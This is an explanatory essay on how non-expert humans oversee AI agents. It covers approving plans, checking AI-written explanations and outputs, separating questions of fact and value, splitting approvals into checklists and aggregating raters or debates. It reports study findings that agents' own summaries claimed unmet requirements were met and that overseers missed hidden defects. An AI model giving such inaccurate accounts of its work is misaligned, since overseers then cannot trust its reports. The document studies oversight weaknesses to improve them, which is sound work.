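An AI-written explanation can contain the same mistake as the plan. For the impossible robot plan, a model might write, "The robot collects C on the way to room 3, which saves a second trip." The explanation gives a sensible reason for the route but leaves out that the gripper is full.

The closest test of such explanations used finished tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), employees of a large technology firm used a record of an AI agent's steps to check its answers to everyday questions. Each of the three studies had 12 participants. One question was how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In several runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the participants who checked those runs noticed.

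The second study compared three summaries of records from GPT-4o. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The summaries came with different questions, so these figures can't be compared fairly. People can easily miss one badly executed step when the overall plan is sensible. Several who accepted wrong answers said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

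For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list and used records from GPT-5. They prepared the list by hand but copied the agent's own claims into it, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. This makes the list a reasonable stand-in for an AI-written explanation.

Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms. Average confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With 12 people, the size of this effect is uncertain, but the increase is worrying in an interface meant to help people find errors.

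The assumptions seem more useful than the ticks. They showed where the agent had chosen among several options, and two people in the second study used them to find errors. On the photo archive's approval screen, the woman would learn more from "I assumed that the larger copy is always the one to keep" than from a tick beside "duplicates identified". It would be better if the tick came from a separate program that compares the captions before the agent deletes anything.

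### Before, during or after

An agent can ask for approval at different times, and a non-expert can judge different things at each:

| When the agent asks | What she can see | What she can still prevent | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | The intended steps | Everything | Choices that the agent hasn't made yet, such as which picture it will treat as the duplicate |
| During the work | The next action, with real file names | That action and all later ones | Whether the steps add up to what she wants |
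| Afterwards | The result | Only harm that hasn't happened yet, or that someone can undo | A lost caption that she doesn't think to look for |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. If the agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person can no longer prevent it.

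People may contribute more before the work starts by saying what they want than by reviewing a plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a planning feature for Microsoft Excel with 24 spreadsheet users. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan. On average, people expressed 4.1 requirements in reply to the questions and only 0.7 after seeing the plan. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan, and just two edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so.

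The questions came first, so people had less to add when the plan appeared. The finished spreadsheets were also similar to those people made without the planning feature. The researchers hadn't planted any faults, so the study can't show whether people would have caught a bad plan. But a designer shouldn't assume that people will study a plan just because it is on the screen. Even in Ghosh and colleagues' cognitive forcing experiment, only four of the 12 people interviewed read the plan before the draft.

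Asking the user to check during the work can stop an early mistake from spoiling everything after it. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, 26 steps may need redoing. If she checks after every 10 steps, only six may need redoing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules these checks by weighing the time they take against the time spent on repairs. In an experiment with 48 people, this scheduling reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. These results don't show whether people caught more errors. A later section covers the problems with asking after every step.

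Checking the output after a plan is carried out can also miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python check a coding agent's work. Some of the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. People found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The six beginners, who come closest to non-expert raters, fixed only 2 of 12.

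Researchers disagree about when people should supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents as the agents work, because reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch errors. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such monitoring defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, so people should supervise before and after it acts instead. The hidden defects and the badly chosen itinerary support the first view. The effort that monitoring takes supports the second. One person interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said they would rather do the task than check every step.

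*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a middle position, calling for human decisions at set points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. For the photo archive, the agent could list the duplicates without asking, then pause before the first permanent deletion and show the woman the pairs of pictures. If it moved the smaller copies to a holding folder instead, she could also check afterwards and still get them back.

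These choices matter more as agents take on longer tasks. The two main experiments used plans written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old, for tasks that needed only a few actions or about ten robot steps. Zhou and colleagues report that agents' tasks often take 30 steps and last 10 to 30 minutes. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

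A plan can stay short even when the task is long. Kumar and colleagues limited their agent's plans to seven one-sentence steps and told it to leave out technical details, so that people could read the plans easily. With a limit like this, a more capable agent does more work for each sentence of the plan, and the person approving the plan sees a smaller share of that work.

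## Questions of fact and questions of value

The plan for the photo archive raises two yes-or-no questions for the woman: "Will this delete the only copy of any photo?" and "Is it acceptable to email the relatives without asking them first?" Comparing the files would settle the first question, but nothing in the archive would settle the second.

### Two questions in one approval

"Do you approve this plan?" makes her answer both questions but report only one result. In the simplest case, she approves only if she is satisfied on both counts:

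| | She thinks the email is acceptable | She thinks the email is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| She believes every photo will survive | Approves | Refuses |
| She believes a photo will be lost | Refuses | Refuses |

If she refuses, the designer can't tell whether the agent should check the files again or leave out the email. If she approves, her answer can still cause trouble in two ways. She may wrongly believe that every deleted photo has a larger copy, a mistake she would want someone to correct. Or she may not mind the email although her cousin does, in which case nobody is mistaken but the cousin may be furious.

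A single verdict can also hide errors when the person judging agrees with the answer or plan. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judging AI answers favoured those that shared their stance and were less sensitive to errors. Similarly, a woman keen to share her pictures might approve a plan without thinking much about what it deletes.

The two questions overlap, because whether the email is acceptable depends partly on who can open the link. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on how people judge AI systems, argues that developers can't cleanly separate facts from values. The woman can still ask what her relatives would disagree about if they all knew the same facts. If her cousin stops objecting after learning that the link needs a password, their disagreement was about a fact, but if the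 cousin still objects, it is probably about values.

People who use agents at work also seem to have several questions in mind. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared not only whether an agent had permission to act, but also whether the action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Evidence can show whether an action can be undone, but it can't settle whether an irreversible action is worth the risk.

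### Data an agent needs and data it may share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States both questions of fact and questions of value about AI agents. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant. For tasks such as booking a flight, they selected the data the assistant would need, which is a question of fact. They also said whether it could share each piece of data, which is a question of value. A quarter of these permission questions included data that the task didn't require.

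| Did the task need the data? | Did the person think so? | How often the person allowed sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

The percentages combine the answers "always share" and "yes, but ask me next time". If people had allowed exactly the data they thought necessary, the four figures would be 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. Instead, they refused 11% of the time when they rightly thought the assistant needed the data, and agreed 38% of the time when they rightly thought it didn't.

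Their beliefs about the facts clearly also mattered. They shared unneeded data about twice as often when they mistakenly thought the assistant needed it. But correcting this mistake might not eliminate the whole difference, because people may make it more often with harmless data, which they would share anyway.

Wu and colleagues count a permission as "appropriate" if the person shares necessary data or withholds unnecessary data. By this standard, nobody in the study answered every question appropriately. But someone who withholds his passport number from a booking agent may know that the agent needs it and prefer to type it in himself. People withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases, and more than a third of those who did so had named finance as an area where privacy worried them, so Wu and colleagues think many of these refusals were deliberate.

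The assistant was imaginary and nobody's data was shared, so people might be stricter or more careless with a real agent. The results are still useful for designing an approval screen, because they show that a designer can't predict whether people will permit an action just from whether those people think it is necessary.

### Judging features and judging rules

One natural way to handle values is to agree on a rule first and then ask people only about facts. If the rule bans large dogs, people are asked only whether a dog is large, and a dog they call large breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people reach the same verdicts this way as when they judge directly whether the rule was broken (*Judging facts, judging norms*).

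The researchers invented rules for four settings. An object broke the rule if it had any one of three features:

| Setting | Objects | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meal policy | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
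| Apartment pet code | Photos of dogs | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Forum guidelines | Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 objects. For each object, 20 people who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the object broke the rule. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then selected the features that justified their verdict. In total, the researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

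The answers about features implied more violations than the direct verdicts did. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the two groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for outfits and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so chance inflates them. If two random groups of 20 judged an object that divides people evenly, their results would differ by about 13 points on average even if both groups answered the same question. When differences in opposite directions cancel out, the gap is less than 8 points for outfits and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

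The researchers also tested each object separately. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with outfits and dogs in between. The result for comments could be due to chance alone, since a test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects when the groups don't differ. The result for meals is far too high for that. With 20 people per group, the test also misses most differences smaller than about 30 points on objects that divide opinion. The two groups differed significantly on 63% of the meals where at least 20% of the feature group disagreed with the rest.

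The gap might have arisen because people who saw the rule understood the situation better, since a skirt may seem short for an office but not for a party. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the same questions about features and told them the purpose, such as judging whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The gap remained. For meals and dogs, the added context did not significantly change the answers about features. For comments, it increased the share of comments with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

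The gap also appeared in AI models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on either the feature labels or the direct verdicts, then tested them against direct verdicts on new objects. The models trained on features were less accurate and reported more false violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

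This comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues defend that choice on the grounds that the models are supposed to reproduce human judgements, but they leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to give a verdict and then the reasons. A school that wanted its dress code enforced to the letter might prefer the stricter labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule has been violated. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly saying that it breaks the pet code could lead to its owner losing their home. In signal detection terms, people would change their criterion (how much evidence they require) but not their sensitivity (how well they tell cases apart).

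### Could the counting explain the gap?

There is a less interesting explanation. The people judging features had three chances to report a violation by mistake, while the people judging the rule had only one. If an object has none of the features and a person wrongly reports each one with probability f, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)³

| False alarm rate per question | At least one false alarm in three questions | Excess over a single question |
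|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| 10% | 27% | 17 points |

Error rates of 5% to 10% could therefore produce gaps as large as those in the experiment, even if nobody gave anyone the benefit of the doubt. Errors would produce a smaller gap if a person tended to make them on the same objects, and only a small gap for objects that clearly have one of the features.

The researchers partly answer this by comparing the groups on each feature separately. People who judged the rule reported 11 of the 12 features less often, and adding up errors across three questions can't explain a difference on one feature.

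But the groups answered the questions about features for different purposes. Those who judged the rule selected features as reasons for a verdict they had just given. People who have said that a dog is allowed may avoid calling it large because that would contradict their verdict. People who have said that it isn't allowed may give only the most obvious reason, although the task asked for all of them. Either habit would lower the counts without changing what people see in the picture.

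For some of the objects, the researchers also asked for the verdict after the features instead of before, and found no significant difference in the verdicts. So giving the verdict first probably doesn't explain why the verdicts were lenient. But this check compared only verdicts, so it doesn't show that people reported the features as freely as they would have without a rule to apply. The researchers also asked some people whether an object complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it, and again found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that automatic yes answers distorted the direct verdicts, but the people judging features still had three chances to answer yes automatically.

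A fairer comparison would ask each group one question. One group could be asked "Is this dog large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking?" and the other "Does this dog break the rule against large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking dogs?" If the second group still said yes less often, the extra chances for error couldn't explain the difference.

Even then, leniency might not be the only reason. People may consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, and decide that a large but sleepy old dog is no problem in an apartment. This would also make direct verdicts differ from a mechanical count of features, although the added context should have revealed some of this effect. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' verdicts depended on both the wording and the purpose of a rule, and tracked human intuitions.

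The size of the gap is also specific to the experiment. The researchers chose objects that arguably had at least one of the features, whereas an ordinary collection of outfits or comments would contain more easy cases.

None of the objects was an AI plan, and the effect could even be reversed for AI plans. A lenient verdict on an outfit protects the wearer from being sent home to change. If the woman stops the agent, she loses only some convenience, while a lenient verdict on the email could harm the relatives in the pictures. She might therefore give the relatives the benefit of the doubt, or she might give it to the agent because she wants the work done. It would take an experiment with plans to find out which.

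Asking about facts before asking for a verdict might also matter more for a complicated plan than for a picture of a dog. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the likelihood that he committed the crime. A trial involves much more evidence than a photograph, and a plan with forty file operations is somewhere in between. (The next section covers splitting an approval into a checklist.)

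### What a disagreement means

Suppose ten relatives look at the plan. If seven say that every photo will survive and three say that one won't, one group is wrong, and they can find out which by opening the right folder. But all ten may understand the plan perfectly and still split seven to three on whether the email is acceptable, and the woman needs to know about that disagreement.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear instructions or other mistakes, and "signal" when it comes from people's own beliefs and experiences. It places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity rather than in two categories. The question of whether a dog is large fits this approach because it is about the dog, but two people who know the dog's exact weight can still disagree if nobody has said how heavy a large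 dog is.

Researchers can find out how much of a disagreement is error by asking people to check their answers. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained their labels. Their agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after they checked one another's, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the second rise is automatic, because labels that other annotators reject drop out, and those may include unusual but defensible readings. Some variation remained even after both checks, with an average of 1.28 different labels per item.

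Statistics can separate the parts of a disagreement to some extent. The formula for ratings in the section on forced choices had terms for an output's quality, the rater's personal generosity and random error. For value-laden questions it needs one more:

score(x) = q(x) + b + g(x) + e

Here g(x) is the rater's own view of this particular item, such as a dislike of shared links in someone otherwise easy-going about AI plans. If she rates the same plan again, g(x) should stay the same while the random error e changes, so researchers need repeated ratings to tell g(x) and e apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly separates item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and interactions between items and annotators. In its case study, much of the disagreement was systematic rather than random.

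But a consistent view isn't necessarily a value. If a man wrongly believes that shared links are always private, he will approve every plan that sends one, and his answers will look as stable as a principle. Only telling him the truth and asking him again would show the difference. (A later section covers people whose existing beliefs affect how they judge disputed facts.)

Experts can also disagree systematically. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had experts rate AI replies about mental health. One expert consistently judged the replies more harmful and less therapeutically adequate than the others did, and put more emphasis on cultural context. Averaging their ratings could therefore produce a score that none of them agreed with. Averaging makes more sense when people are estimating the same fact.

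### Describing views or applying one standard

A designer who asks a value-laden question has to decide whose values the answers should express. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive labelling encourages raters to give their own views, as in a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive labelling has them apply one standard someone else has written, whether or not they agree with it.

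Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 60 people, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. They assigned 20 people at random to each of three sets of instructions:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
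| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters agreed 73.9% of the time, but the low kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because roughly four fifths of the labels were the same. It is more useful to compare the group given detailed guidelines with the group given a short definition. Both answered the same question, but people given the short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their personal feelings, so anyone who wants raters to apply a standard has to spell it out.

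High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines were fair. Whoever wrote the guidelines had already decided the value question, and could have decided it badly, but other people can read written guidelines and challenge them. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a designer never chooses between the two approaches, the labels neither describe people's views clearly nor apply one standard consistently.

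The family could use both approaches for the archive:

| Question | What a disagreement may mean |
|---|---|
| "Would you mind if the agent emailed this link without asking you?" | The relatives want different things, or they have different beliefs about who can open the link |
| "Does this plan break our rule that nobody shares a child's picture without asking a parent?" | Somebody misread the plan or the rule, or the rule doesn't cover this case |

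The question about the rule is closer to a question of fact, but the relatives first have to agree on the rule. They will also find gaps in it, such as whether it covers a picture of a cousin who was a child in 1985 and is now fifty. A family's rule will be a sentence or two long, while Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021.

The word "descriptive" can be confusing here. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions about features, not for questions about whether something breaks a rule. They class both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive because neither asks directly whether something breaks a rule. If their leniency result holds, people might be more likely to say that a post meets the criteria for hate speech than that it breaks a forum's policy, even if the two standards are identical.

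### How much people disagree about AI systems

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias and two kinds of sensitivity to others. The researchers report disagreement in 85.3% of cases.

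That number includes any difference on a five-point scale, and each response had about three raters, so it can be high even when raters hold the same view. Suppose three people share exactly the same view, but each chooses the matching point only half the time and is otherwise equally likely to go one point too high or too low. They would "disagree" in about 84% of cases.

The differences between groups are better evidence, because random slips alone wouldn't produce them. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered answers, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. Still, nobody could predict a person's verdict very well from their group, since agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where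 1 is perfect agreement.

People also want different things from AI in general. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that preferences varied most consistently with gender, education and cultural region. For example, people with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness. But such patterns depend on the question. Wu and colleagues found no substantial difference between men and women in the permissions they gave an agent, although older people were less willing to let it always share their data.

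Researchers have drawn different conclusions from Wu and colleagues' data. Wu and colleagues stress that people's permissions are often similar, which helps them to predict one person's choices from another's. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reanalysed the data, stresses that preferences differ widely and that few requests get the same verdict from everybody. Wu and colleagues' prediction system was right 66.9% of the time without data on a person's earlier permissions, and information from just one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8%. Both conclusions can therefore be true, since other people's choices are informative but individuals also have preferences of their own.

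People may differ in ways that their choices between AI responses don't show. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 language models in English and found that almost all their answers expressed secular and individualist values, even when the researchers made the models' word choices more random. If someone with traditional values has to choose between two such answers, her choice is little evidence of what she would have liked to read.

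### Why experiments favour factual questions

The experiments on plans in the previous sections mostly tested factual faults, such as a full gripper or a missing step, because researchers can only count mistakes if they know the right answer.

Irving and Askell explain the problem for a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would like to use debate for questions they can't answer any other way, but then nobody can tell whether the judge chose the right side. Irving and Askell therefore recommend starting with questions whose answers are known to the experimenters but not to the judge. In one small prototype, two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. In more realistic versions, two experts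 could argue about a question their field has settled.

They expect this to become harder as questions involve more values. Tests of ethical bias, for instance, often concern subjects people disagree about, so experimenters may have no reliable answer to compare with.

The preference for questions of fact is sensible, but it means the evidence may not apply to questions of value. A person who notices a full gripper may not notice that a plan would embarrass her cousin. Irving and Askell list as an open question whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in another. It is also unclear what better judgement of a value-laden question would look like. Researchers have no agreed list of flawed plans, so if listing faults first makes the woman refuse the email more often, they can't use detection and false alarm rates to tell whether she has become more discerning or only more suspicious.

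Some partial tests don't need a right answer. Irving and Askell describe an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. The names significantly changed the chance of a reply. People who agree that the name shouldn't matter can see that something is wrong without knowing which applicants deserved an interview. A researcher could likewise show people the same archive plan under the names of two software companies and see whether they find the email more acceptable under one name than the other. But someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant. For example, people may have a good reason to answer differently depending on whether the children in the pictures are the woman's own or her cousin's.

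Researchers could also compare a person's quick verdict with the one she gives after a week, with all the facts and no time pressure. This is a modest version of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which Irving and Askell describe as the answer people would give with their biases pointed out, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. If most people changed their minds about the email, their quick verdicts would be a poor guide to what they want. If they didn't, the verdicts would at least be stable, though they could still reflect prejudice. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain even after unlimited reflection, so this test can't produce one correct answer for the whole family.

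Irving and Askell suggest that when an AI system recognises such a disagreement, it should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the decision to further human discussion. The agent could send each household a private link to its own pictures, or hold the email until everyone has replied. Waiting is usually safe, but they point out that a driver whose brakes have failed has to choose quickly which way to swerve. The family can take a month to discuss the email, unless the archive's subscription ends before then.

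## Splitting an approval into parts and combining the answers

Instead of one verdict on the whole plan, the screen could ask the woman with the photo archive four narrow questions:

1. Does every file on the deletion list have a larger copy?
2. Does any of those files have a caption that the larger copy lacks?
3. Who will be able to open the link?
4. Has everyone in the pictures agreed to the email?

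Each of the four questions is easier to answer than "Do you approve this plan?" because she only has to think about one thing at a time. She may also check the captions because the list mentions them. If she objects, the agent gets some idea of what to change. But somebody has to combine the four answers into one decision, and a list of forty questions would probably tempt her to settle for good-enough answers.

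### Rating a long answer sentence by sentence

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared rating whole answers to medical questions with rating individual sentences. The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with three answers, one from a physician and one each from the AI models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care rated the answers, with three physicians rating each answer. In the coarse version, they judged the whole answer. In the fine-grained version, they judged one highlighted sentence at a time, for up to six randomly chosen sentences. In both versions, they rated whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant to the patient's question, and whether it communicated the risks.

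| | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that fine-grained rating suits factual qualities and coarse rating suits qualities that depend on context. A sentence about a drug is mostly right or wrong by itself, but its relevance depends on the sentences around it. Risks are difficult to rate in both versions because raters have to notice missing warnings, which they can't highlight.

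Much of the gain in agreement on correctness may mean only that the physicians found little to object to. When rated sentence by sentence, the three sources of answers scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for correctness. If these scores are roughly the share of answers that the physicians called correct, two physicians who marked answers correct at random at those rates would agree about 94% of the time. The measure used here, Randolph's kappa, assumes that chance produces only 50% agreement between two options, so it would score these random ratings at 0.87.

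The physicians' scores are a better argument for splitting. Their answers were shorter than the AI models', and scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole but 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters who judged whole answers mistook length for quality. Non-experts could easily make the same mistake, perhaps more often, because they have less else to judge by.

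The raters were experts, which limits what else carries over to non-experts. Seeing "isotretinoin is a form of vitamin A" by itself doesn't help a non-expert judge whether it is true, so splitting helps her only if it produces questions she can answer. The loss of context probably does carry over, because it comes from hiding the rest of the text.

Fine-grained rating also took 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results in about half the time. That shortcut is sensible for comparing AI models but would be a poor way to approve a plan, because an unrated sentence may describe a harmful step, such as deleting the photographs.

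### Non-experts who see one step each

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested splitting on people who lacked the relevant knowledge. Experts read a film review and made a claim, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. They supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Each non-expert saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked too weak, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

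People who saw only the main claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With the full arguments, the combined judgements rejected 24 of 25 false claims, but also 14 of 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-off for "too weak" after seeing the data. With another reasonable cut-off, the method rejected 16 of the false claims and 12 of the true ones.

These results are weak evidence that splitting itself helps. The people who did no better than chance had no quotations, so the improvement may show only that evidence helps. A fairer comparison is between arguments with one step and arguments with about four, and Ought couldn't establish a difference between those.

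With the second cut-off, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread. Both were fair, but the reviewer had been glad about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no single step showed this.

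### When the parts don't add up

Plans can have the same kind of gap. "Delete the smaller copies" is harmless if the larger ones remain, and "shrink the large pictures to save space" is harmless if the originals exist elsewhere. Together they leave the family with only shrunken copies, so a list of questions needs at least one about the whole plan.

A list made from the plan's own steps also leaves out whatever the plan leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that splitting an answer into its claims did not show AI judges what was missing, whereas splitting a reference answer did. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) ties every item to a quotation from the task and fixes the list before anyone sees the agent's work. That is another reason to ask the woman what she wants before the agent shows its plan.

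A fixed list can make judges more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a fixed list raised the correlation between AI judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82, although the judges have not yet been compared with human experts. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer criteria made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

False alarms also add up, as they did with the three features in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. If each of ten independent checks wrongly flags a sound plan 5% of the time, and any flag means rejection, the list rejects 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of sound plans. The table adds flawed plans, each with a single fault that the right check catches 70% of the time:

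| Rule | False alarm rate of each check | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag rejects the plan | 5% | 0.81 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| Two flags reject the plan | 5% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| One flag rejects the plan | 1% | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1.91 |

Requiring two flags is a bad remedy here, because a plan with one fault usually gets only one flag. It is better to use fewer, more precise checks, or to treat a flag as a reason to look again. The second look takes little effort because the reviewer already knows where to look.

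For questions of value, there may be no correct way to combine the answers. Sharing wedding pictures and writing to all the relatives may each be fine, but the bride may object to sending all the relatives the pictures if her divorce came through last week. The designer also has to know what people care about before writing the questions. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) predicted where people would disagree about toxic comments from the spread of answers to narrow questions. Any three questions about types of toxicity predicted the disagreement better than three questions about sarcasm, coded language and the comment's target.

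### Adding more people

A designer can also put the same question to several people and take the majority answer. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this helps. If n raters (an odd number) judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. For eleven raters:

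| Each rater is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 25% of the time |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 92% |

So a majority magnifies whatever tendency the raters already have. Its chance of being right also depends on its lead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is the probability that a single rater is right. When p is 0.7, a 6–5 vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater, while a 9–2 vote is right more than 99% of the time.

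A simple majority may also be the wrong rule for approvals. The rater in the first section rejects 50% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. A majority of eleven such raters would almost never reject a sound plan, but would still catch only half of the flawed ones. If three votes to reject were enough to stop a plan, the group would catch 97% of the flawed plans and reject 9% of the sound ones.

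### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures assume that the raters' mistakes are independent. If people are right 90% of the time about 60% of plans, but only 40% of the time about the rest because those plans contain a trap such as a lost caption, they are right 70% of the time on average. Condorcet's formula would then give 92% for a majority of eleven. But that majority would be right about nearly all the ordinary plans and only 25% of the traps, which makes 70% overall, no better than one person. With 101 people, the majority would be right just 61% of the time, because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the traps.

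People do make mistakes in the same direction. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side sometimes used a biased argument, and they sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). If eleven people each independently had a 62% chance of siding with that debater, a majority would do so about 80% of the time.

AI judges often share even more of their mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from the same model had almost perfectly correlated errors, so taking a vote among three of them had almost no benefit. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three different models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

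### Confidence and discussion

Votes from raters who know more should count for more. The best weight for an independent rater who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. A designer rarely knows p, so she might use the raters' own confidence instead.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Some read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers also combined individual answers into group votes:

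| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

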